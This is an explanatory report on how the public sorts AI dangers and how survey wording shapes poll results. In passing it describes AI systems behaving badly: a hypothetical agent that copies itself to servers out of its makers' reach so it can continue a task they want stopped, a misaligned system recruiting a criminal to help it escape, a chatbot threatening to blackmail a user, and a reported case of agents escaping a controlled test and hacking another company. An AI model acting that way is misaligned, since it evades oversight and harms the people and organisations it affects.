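# How the public sorts the dangers of AI, and how that affects support for safety policy

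## What kinds of AI danger are there, and how can a survey show how people sort them?

Researchers have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI SHARE database, which holds about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies that ran between 2014 and 2023. Some of this research covers what people think could go wrong with AI and what they want governments to do about it. But "AI danger" can mean very different things, and a measure that reduces one danger may not affect another. A law against AI-written scams does little to address the worry that machines will stop obeying people, and better brakes on self-driving cars do nothing about unemployment. So it matters whether people distinguish between the dangers, and whether the danger they have in mind is related to the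 measures they support.

In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses one to help attack a power company. In an accident, nobody intends the harm; the system fails, or somebody uses it carelessly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an accident in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.

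Malice is harm that people think the AI system itself intends. An early version of one leading chatbot produced this message for a user: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as output that no one intended, but a user who reads it as hostile is thinking of malice.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not it has a harmful goal. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers its makers cannot reach and carry on with a task they want to end. Structural harm comes from the way AI changes society and cannot be traced to a single culprit or failure. If firms replace clerks with cheaper software, the clerks lose their jobs even though the software works and nobody has abused it.

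Two questions generate most of this scheme: who acts, a person or a machine, and did the actor intend the harm?

| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts | Misuse | Accident (careless use) |
| A machine acts | Malice | Accident (system failure) |

Structural harm has no cell of its own, because no single actor causes it. Loss of control does not fit neatly either. It means that people can no longer do much about a system, and it could start in several cells. Someone might order a system to evade its overseers, or the system might follow a badly chosen goal. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilization, is defined by the size of the harm, so it is not a sixth kind. An engineered plague or a runaway system could cause harm on that scale.

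### Where the experts' categories come from

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, the person who abused the system or the system that failed, so they added a third category for structural risks. They use the First World War as an example. On one reading of its origins, railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, although the trains ran as designed. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a country with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a cause structural if changing one agent's behaviour would not have reduced the risk much.

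The test is harder to apply than it sounds, as their own example of the 2018 Uber crash shows. A self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident, but it also involved carelessness and a structural problem, so a survey respondent could reasonably put it under any of the three.

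The accident category is hard to apply to harm caused by negligence. In the comments on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that much of the existential risk ("x-risk") comes from unintended events that involve too much negligence to count as accidents. Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

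Shah and his DeepMind colleagues sort AI dangers into four groups by "which actor, if any, has bad intent": misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. Mistakes are harms that the AI does not foresee, while misalignment covers harms that it causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the system picked up in training. They also warn that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape.

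Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* from existing lists of risks. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, coded by entity (human or AI), intent, and timing (before or after the system's release). In these lists, AI systems are the cause of 42% of the risks and humans of 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. About a fifth of the risks have a mixed or unclear actor and nearly a third have no clear intent, so experts often leave open who causes a harm and whether it is intended. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so a machine could meet this standard without any ill will.

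The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. Many lay readers would probably associate loss of control more with malice. The experts seem to have in mind something more like one of the report's small examples, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal and pursued it competently. If a far more capable system had a wrong goal and a reason to avoid being switched off, people could lose control of it even if it had no malice. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, only by a system's observable behaviour, and assume nothing about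 consciousness.

They also distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they end up with little say. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a similar distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control. The gradual kind is hard to distinguish from structural harm.

Researchers use the same terms for different dangers, so two polls can report different levels of worry about "misuse" simply because they asked about different things. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word to mean unethical use, of which use with malicious motives is only the clearest case. For Shah and colleagues, the user must intend harm. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), includes pupils who generate conspiracy theories in class under "malicious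 use" and pupils who have a chatbot write their essays under "undisclosed/unwelcome use". It uses "misuse" for what people do when they misunderstand a system's limits, which is close to an accident. "Malicious AI" is even more ambiguous, because it can refer to a criminal who uses AI or to the AI itself.

### Ways to find out how people sort the dangers

The most open method is to ask people what worries them and let them answer in their own words. Researchers then give each answer a code, such as "job loss" or "hackers". Ideally, two researchers do this separately to see whether they agree. This method shows which dangers come to mind unprompted, but people may also worry about dangers they don't mention, or lack the words for a danger they sense. Researchers also still choose the codes, and they may misread an answer such as "it will take over", which could refer to armies of robots or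 to jobs.

In a rating survey, everyone scores the same list of dangers. This makes people and groups easy to compare, but the researchers have already sorted the dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a list of 24 risks. One item, "weapons & cyberattacks", covers people who use AI as a weapon. Another, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score for "dangerous capabilities" whether the rater was thinking of a terrorist or an AI that escapes human control. Some people also rate dangers they had never thought about before reading the list.

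Depending on its wording, a survey question can measure how likely people think a danger is or how much it frightens them. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in 189 public opinion studies dealt with what people know or believe, and only 4% with what they feel.

In a forced choice, people must pick one answer. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, a March 2025 survey, asked voters to choose between strict rules for safe and fair AI, "even if it slows innovation", and fewer rules, even if the risk grows. Such a question reveals priorities that ratings hide, because people who rate everything as important have to give something up. But it also forces people without a ranking to make one, and it can leave out a third answer. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than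 risks, and 43% said the two were equal. Leaving out the 43% would make the public look split two to one between pessimists and optimists.

A survey can describe a danger through a scenario instead of an abstract label. Li and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one, a cook asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests a cereal that contains nuts. A computer randomly assigned the 960 American participants to scenarios.

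Random assignment means that chance alone decides who reads which story. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference. (Random sampling determines who takes the survey in the first place, and it allows researchers to generalize a percentage to a whole country.) The nut recipe story differs from the conspiracy theory story in setting, victim and stakes as well as intent, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of intent. To do that, researchers need two versions of one story that differ only in intent.

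### What an average hides

The remaining methods look for patterns in ratings. In this invented example, six people rate their worry about three dangers from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

| Person | Criminals run AI scams | Criminals use AI to attack the power grid | Nobody can switch an AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Eva | 1 | 2 | 4 |
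| Femi | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

Ana, Ben and Carla fear criminals, while Dev, Eva and Femi fear the AI itself. A newspaper with only the bottom row would miss these two camps and report that people worry equally about all three dangers.

A correlation measures this with a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together across people. Zero means there is no straight-line pattern. To calculate it, we find how far each person's rating of each danger is above or below the average for that danger, multiply the person's two distances, and add up the results. For scams and the grid attack, the sum is 14. We then adjust for how widely the ratings spread by dividing by the square root of 18 × 12, where 18 and 12 are the sums of the squared distances for each danger. The result is about 0.95, so people who fear scams more also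 tend to fear the grid attack more. For scams and the AI that nobody can switch off, the correlation is about −0.89, so people who fear one more tend to fear the other less.

With 20 dangers there are 190 such pairs, too many to compare by eye, so researchers use factor analysis to summarize them. A factor is an underlying tendency that they infer from ratings that rise and fall together, as a teacher infers mathematical ability when pupils do well in both algebra and geometry. In the invented table, one factor would explain nearly all of the pattern in the ratings, with fear of criminals at one end and fear of the machine at the other. Psychologists who applied this method to older technologies found the dimensions they call dread and unknown risk.

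Researchers also use judgment when they choose which dangers to include, how many factors to keep and what to call them. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US registered voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, and the researchers counted scenarios as a cluster when their ratings correlated above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, one rating accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, and a stricter cut-off could break up the clusters.

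The same study reports a regression coefficient, which is the average change in one measure when another rises by one unit, with any other measures in the calculation held constant. Researchers use coefficients to link fears to other things, such as support for a law. In this study, one unit is the step from expert to voter, and voters rated existential risks as more likely than experts did, by 0.656 on the model's scale. The standard error, which measures how much the result could vary by chance, was 0.171, so the plausible range is roughly 0.32 to 0.99. A coefficient like this does not establish a cause. If people who fear loss of control also favour a ban, distrust of technology companies might cause both.

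Correlations between fears are similarly weak evidence of how people categorize dangers. Some people give every item on a list a high rating, which makes separate dangers look like one. Even a genuine correlation shows only that people who fear one danger tend to fear the other. Someone can worry about both scams and runaway machines while seeing them as different kinds of danger.

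## What do people say when they describe AI dangers in their own words?

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In 2021 the figure was 37%. A question like this measures how many people worry. Open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, help to find out what they worry about.

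People's answers depend partly on what they think AI is. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 what type of AI first comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction and only 1% mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation. The question wasn't about danger, but the results suggest that far more people picture a chatbot than a robot when asked about "AI" in a survey.

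### What Americans call dangerous

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults to rate the risks of AI for society, then asked the 57% who rated them high or very high to explain why (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the loss of accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% (about 6% of all adults) mentioned crime and other misuse.

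In the experts' terms, the most common reason is a structural harm. The 17% who seem to fear loss of control may instead be worried about regulation. The man Pew quotes as an example wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about lawmakers. He could believe that without expecting any system to resist being switched off.

The polling company Civiqs kept these two worries apart. In its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. Between April and August 2025, it also asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and got 4,565 usable answers. Civiqs used AI to help sort each answer under the single theme it expressed most strongly, and its staff reviewed the results. The right-hand column below roughly matches these themes to the experts' kinds of danger, which Civiqs did not use.

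| Theme | Share of answers | Nearest expert kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% | Accident, sometimes misuse |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% | Misuse |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | None (a missing safeguard) |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | Structural harm |
| Job displacement and social or economic impact | 9% | Structural harm |
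| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | Misuse |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | Loss of control or malice |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | Unclear |
| Biased programming and output | 7% | Accident or misuse |
| Environmental impact | 2% | Structural harm |
| Educational impacts and cheating | 1% | Structural harm or misuse |

Counting deepfakes, 22% of people mentioned misuse, about as many as mentioned mistakes and false output. More people complained of weak oversight (12%) than of autonomous machines (8%). If the answers to Pew were similar, most of Pew's 17% were thinking about weak oversight too.

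Several themes fit more than one of the experts' categories. Under autonomous AI, one person feared a system that would work "outside the parameters of its makers", which requires no ill will. Another thought that AI was "already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it", which is closer to malice. Civiqs counted both answers in the same 8%, so we can't tell how many people held each view. On bias, some people suspected programmers of inserting their politics deliberately, and others thought it happened by accident. One person even saw a culprit in job loss, the standard example of a harm without one, and wrote, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me".

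The question presupposes that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out people who saw no danger or seemed unsure. These are therefore shares of the people who named a danger, not of the whole public.

### What people notice when they picture a particular use

Li and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon University team that invented the chatbot Waso, tried to find out what people notice when they think about a concrete situation. They wrote two scenarios for each of 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways that a system, its makers or its users cause harm. These include made-up facts, missing common sense, biased data, careless data collection and malicious use.

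The 960 participants took the survey in August 2025. About half read only about an everyday use of AI, such as the cook who asks for nut-free recipes, and said what could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated its likelihood. The survey had 48 versions, with about 20 people in each. Two researchers coded the answers to each open question, and one worked alone only after the two had reached high agreement.

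When people had to say what could go wrong, they mostly described bad output: poor or unsatisfactory answers (27.8%) and made-up facts (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use, how companies collect and use data, whether companies make a system's limits clear, or whether developers foresee how people will use it. Li and colleagues think this is because users can see a wrong answer but not the decisions that went into a system before its release. People who used no AI tools brought up data collection more often, and one of them said that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism".

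The participants were unusually experienced with AI. In this sample, 93% had used a generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults who had used ChatGPT in a Pew survey from the same year. The wider public might mention chatbots making things up less often, since people who have never used a chatbot have had less chance to notice it.

Participants' silence about malicious use is also weak evidence that people overlook it, because most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves as the user, and few people picture themselves as a criminal. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The Civiqs respondents, who weren't asked to imagine themselves as users, put malicious use second.

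The failures that participants came up with most often weren't the ones that others thought most likely, which is another reason not to assume that people consider a danger unlikely because they don't mention it. Participants who were told what went wrong generally rated failures in how people use AI as the most likely kind. Everyone who read about pupils having Waso write their essays called this very likely, while only one person said the same of a scenario in which Waso answers a student with gibberish.

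Before they saw a scenario, participants explained their opinion of AI's impact, and 12.8% mentioned job losses, 11.6% environmental damage and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. In response to the scenarios, they named a much wider range of consequences, including lawsuits, lost money and bodily injury.

The dangers people named depended heavily on the setting. In one scenario, a quizmaster asks for African countries that start with K, and Waso wrongly answers that there are none, though Kenya is one. Participants who considered this scenario mentioned false beliefs and lost trust. In another, Waso includes nuts in the recipe for the allergic friend, and 17 of about 20 participants mentioned bodily injury. Li and colleagues class both errors as failures of common sense. Participants also tended to name similar consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. The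 researchers conclude that people tie risks to the context of use rather than to particular failures.

The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. Each of the 24 scenarios had its own setting, so no two failures occurred in the same one. A nut allergy, for example, makes people think of injury however the recipe goes wrong. Testing whether the type of failure also matters would require versions of the same story with different failures. The K example is also shaky, because at least two of the four experts who checked each scenario disagreed that this one showed a failure of common sense.

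Participants rated physical harm as less likely than other harms. Li and colleagues point out that physical harm is also the rarest in publicly reported incidents, and that people may take more care when the stakes are high. One participant had asked AI for recipes but would not for a friend with an allergy, because "It could be life and death". A low likelihood rating can therefore come from someone who takes the danger very seriously.

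### How AI researchers answered a similar question

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Of these, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team assigned each answer up to three of 51 codes. No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

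The codebook's split between malicious use and misuse seems to match the experts' distinction between intended and unintended harm, but answers can be hard to sort between the two. It defines malicious use as intentional use for harm, and misuse as "Incorrect or inappropriate use of AI", which is mostly what the scheme used here calls an accident. Yet the sample answer for misuse is "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", and the wrong hands could easily be a criminal's. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave specific cases, which left intentions, actors and consequences ambiguous. If AI researchers don't make clear whether they mean a criminal or a careless user, we shouldn't expect the public to.

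O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in media and policy. Few researchers put it first, but the question allowed only one worry, so the 3% excludes anyone who ranked extinction second. Other codes cover related fears about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total at most about 10%, about the same as malicious use. Fewer than 8% of the researchers invited completed the survey, and their answers are now more than two years old.

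There are no matching answers from the public. For its comparison, the team used a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which people ticked harms on a list. Researchers and the British public had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But the survey doesn't show how many members of the public would put extinction first if nobody gave them a list. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has coded people's reasons for doubting that AI could cause extinction, which is a different question. The closest figure is probably the 8% in the Civiqs survey who feared autonomous AI. However, those people were asked how AI is unsafe, not what worries them most, and many may have had something short of extinction in mind.

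### How much depends on the question and the coder

The surveys coded their answers by different rules, so the same answers could produce different rankings. If a woman wrote that scammers will fake her grandson's voice to get her money, Civiqs would have to choose between malicious use and deepfakes, while Pew could give her answer several codes. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name, "in just a few words", the first type of AI that comes to mind, 16% of the replies were coded as "other" and 8% of people gave no reply.

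The wording of a question also affects what people mention. Li and colleagues named the environment in theirs, asking about AI's impact "on you, people around you, society, and the environment", and 11.6% of participants mentioned it. In the Civiqs survey, which asked how AI is unsafe, 2% of answers fell under environmental impact. Li and colleagues were struck by their result because earlier studies had rarely found this concern. They suggest that media coverage has raised awareness, which may also be part of the explanation.

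News probably shapes the answers. One Civiqs respondent brought up faked voices of politicians and fake calls about voter registration, and many mentioned the film *The Terminator*. None of these surveys can distinguish lasting worries from reactions to recent news. The problem is somewhat less serious for Civiqs, which collected answers over four months, than for Li and colleagues, who did nearly all their interviews in one week.

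Open questions can greatly undercount how many people worry about a danger such as job loss. Job loss was the main theme of only 9% of the Civiqs answers. But Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about it when given a list of concerns in 2024. In June 2026, according to TechSpot's report on a later Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

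### Causes and consequences

The experts classify dangers by cause, but someone who answers "lost jobs" or "no more privacy" has named a consequence, which can have many causes.

The answers only partly fit a division in which experts name causes and the public names consequences. Three of the Civiqs themes mainly name a cause (malicious use, lack of control and regulation, and autonomous AI), and they make up 34% of the answers. Five mainly name a consequence (dependence, jobs, privacy, the environment and education), and they make up 30%. The other 36% fall under misinformation, deepfakes and bias, which could be read as either causes or consequences. The two most common reasons in the Pew answers, lost abilities and lost accuracy, are both consequences. Among the AI researchers, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI, which is a cause.

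People's answers depend a lot on the question. They gave consequences when Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact, and causes when asked what could go wrong. So a person who writes only "job losses" may well have a view about who is to blame, but not mention it because the question didn't ask.

Still, we can learn little about how someone sorts the dangers from the consequence they name alone. In one malicious use scenario, a writer uses Waso to invent a fatal train accident, and 12 of about 20 participants said that people would come to believe something false. Seven of about 20 said the same about Waso's innocent mistake over Kenya. A pollster who filed both answers under "misinformation" would lose the distinction between misuse and accident, even if every participant had it clearly in mind. A forced choice between human misuse and AI that acts on its own avoids this problem.

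One person who answers "false information" might want more accurate chatbots, while another who gives the same answer might want a law against forgery. If misinformation is the public's top worry in a poll, that alone is not evidence that people support either measure.

When Li and colleagues asked an open question about who should deal with the harms of AI, 48.9% of participants named governments and regulators and 46.7% named AI companies, often because "They built it". Fewer wanted a shared effort (29.5%) or gave a role to users (11.6%) or the general public (7.1%). Some participants proposed remedies for the causes of harm. They wanted governments to stop people from using AI to steal and scam, companies to add safeguards, and users to check what a chatbot tells them. Others proposed remedies for the consequences. For example, one suggested a universal basic income or job training for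 people who lose their work, which would help them regardless of why they lost it.

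## Do people fear human misuse more than AI acting on its own?

When asked to choose, more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% of adults in a national sample were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that humanity would not be harmed. But in the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

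These results are compatible, because people compared dangers in the first question and considered only one in the second. Someone who was very afraid of both still had to pick one when comparing them. At least 25% of adults must have chosen misuse while also being concerned about human survival, because 73% were concerned and only 48% did not choose misuse. The true figure could be as high as 52%, the share who chose misuse.

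The survival question also didn't specify how AI would threaten people. Someone who pictures a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus could answer "very concerned" and then choose misuse for the same reason. So we can't read the 73% as the share of people who fear AI acting on its own. The 33% is closer, but it combines accidents, loss of control and malice.

The poll shows that Americans are more worried about harm done by people, but it can't show how much more, because a forced choice counts how many people lean each way and not how far they lean. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about such harm. If everyone in a country rated their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous AI at 8, they would all choose misuse, and the poll would report 100% to 0%.

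The lead for misuse was larger when people answered in their own words. In the 2025 Civiqs survey, where they did, answers about misuse outnumbered answers about autonomous AI by almost three to one. In the Quinnipiac poll, which named autonomous agents in the question, the ratio was about 1.6 to one. Naming them probably brought them to mind for people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of them. The surveys also differ in whose answers they counted, and they were taken more than a year apart.

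CBS News asked about each danger separately in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18. Most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although this wasn't the poll's most common worry. Another poll within two weeks of it found that a third feared autonomous AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the question format. People who fear both dangers, but misuse a little more, are counted as fearing autonomous AI when they rate each danger separately but not when they have to choose one.

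The separate rating better indicates how many people would take a warning about runaway AI seriously, while the forced choice better indicates which danger they would want a government to tackle first.

### Next to everyday worries

Besides these two dangers, people worry about more ordinary ones, such as losing a job or believing something false. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, part of its 2024 comparison of the public with AI experts, found that both groups were highly concerned that AI would spread inaccurate information. The public worried more than the experts about job loss.

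The public seems to be more worried than experts about both wages and existential risks. In the 2024 study of 18 scenarios described earlier, voters rated existential risks as more likely than experts did.

The best comparison from 2026 is a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, because people rated several goals on the same scale. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave this rating to promoting innovation, so people weren't just calling everything important. The question was about what the government should do, though, and someone can want the government to protect workers without being afraid of losing work. Ron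 Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was mainly worried about jobs, including his own, and told the reporters, "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7".

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of adults saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses, according to KFI AM 640's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The hacking figure may combine fear of human misuse with fear of AI acting on its own. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, so some of the 73% may have been thinking of the agents rather than criminals.

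A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about a danger that more clearly involves human misuse. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. This is one of the highest figures for any AI danger, but it measures what people expect, not what they fear. It also depends on what people think of foreign governments. Someone who expects China or Russia to attack with every available tool will expect those attacks to include AI, regardless of their own view of the technology.

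In an April 2026 Fox News poll, more voters said AI hurts privacy (63%) than said it hurts job creation (56%), while 13% said it helps privacy and 21% said it helps job creation. Voters were more evenly divided about their own lives, with 30% saying AI hurts and 26% saying it helps. Many people apparently think AI is bad for the country without having noticed much harm to themselves.

### How wording changes the numbers

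The same gap between worry about society and worry about oneself appears in polls about work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, which BusinessWorld reported, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". The second question describes a worse outcome, but one that happens to other people, so the household question is a better measure of how many people feel personally threatened.

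The choice between "could" and "will" matters for a similar reason. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, since everyone's life is at stake. The same person would say no if asked to predict whether AI *will* end humanity. The CBS News finding that people worry AI models will act on their own falls somewhere in between, because people often worry about things they don't expect to happen.

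Questions that ask how likely a danger is avoid some of this ambiguity, but the result then depends on which level of likelihood the pollster reports. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September *Politico* poll of over 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Both figures come from the same question, and a headline could use either. The share who expected foreign attacks also falls, from nearly nine in ten who thought them at least somewhat likely to 43% who thought them very likely.

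The time span a question covers also matters. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, and what they thought was most likely to cause it. Quinnipiac's survival question mentions only "future" systems, so its results combine people who expect a disaster soon with people who are worried about their grandchildren.

The polls also differ in how they describe who gets hurt. Both options in Quinnipiac's forced choice involve harm to "humanity", which makes them easier to compare but may put some people off choosing misuse. For example, a scammer who fakes a grandson's voice to trick his grandmother harms one person rather than humanity. O'Neill's summary of the result referred to people using AI to harm "others", which would include such a victim. The CBS News result is about harm to "people", which could mean anything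 from one death to billions.

"Rogue" and "autonomous" are also easy to confuse. The Quinnipiac press release opens with recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", but describes the choice as one between humans and "autonomous" agents. An autonomous agent works without a person directing each step, as a program that books flights might. A rogue agent has stopped obeying, and the word suggests a machine with a will of its own. Asking about "rogue" agents would probably raise the 33%, but we can't tell from these polls by how much, because none of them randomly assigned people to one word or the other.

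Two Ipsos polls conducted about a month apart suggest that the answer choices can matter as much as the question. In the October poll with ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In the September poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The other half were unsure or didn't answer.

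The September poll found fewer critics of AI than the October one, but critics outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in September, compared with about four to three in October. The most likely explanation is that many people have no firm view and, when pressed, choose "good" somewhat more often than "bad". Opinion could also have changed between the polls, but a jump from 11% to 42% in favour of AI in a month would be extraordinary, especially in a month of bad news.

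### Has fear grown?

Because answers depend so much on wording, only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether fear has grown. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a single poll, so on its own it isn't evidence of a rise.

September 2026 would have been a natural time for fear to increase. OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents was still recent. Early in the month, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development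 and more oversight.

In that poll, the share who saw a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest level since the question was first used in March. But the poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was similar, the margin for the difference between the two months is about 4 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

In April 2025, 44% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked again in March 2026, before the September warnings, the share had risen to 55%. It was 53% after the warnings.

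Other questions that pollsters have repeated also suggest that the rise came earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Pew Research Center's series, the longest here, barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026.

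| Repeated question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
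| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in less than a year, while Pew found almost none over a similar period. This may be partly because Pew offers a middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026. People can become gloomier about AI and still choose that option. Quinnipiac offers only good or harm, so a small change of mood can move someone from one answer to the other.

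Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 considered AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the Rutgers University survey, 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the worry well.

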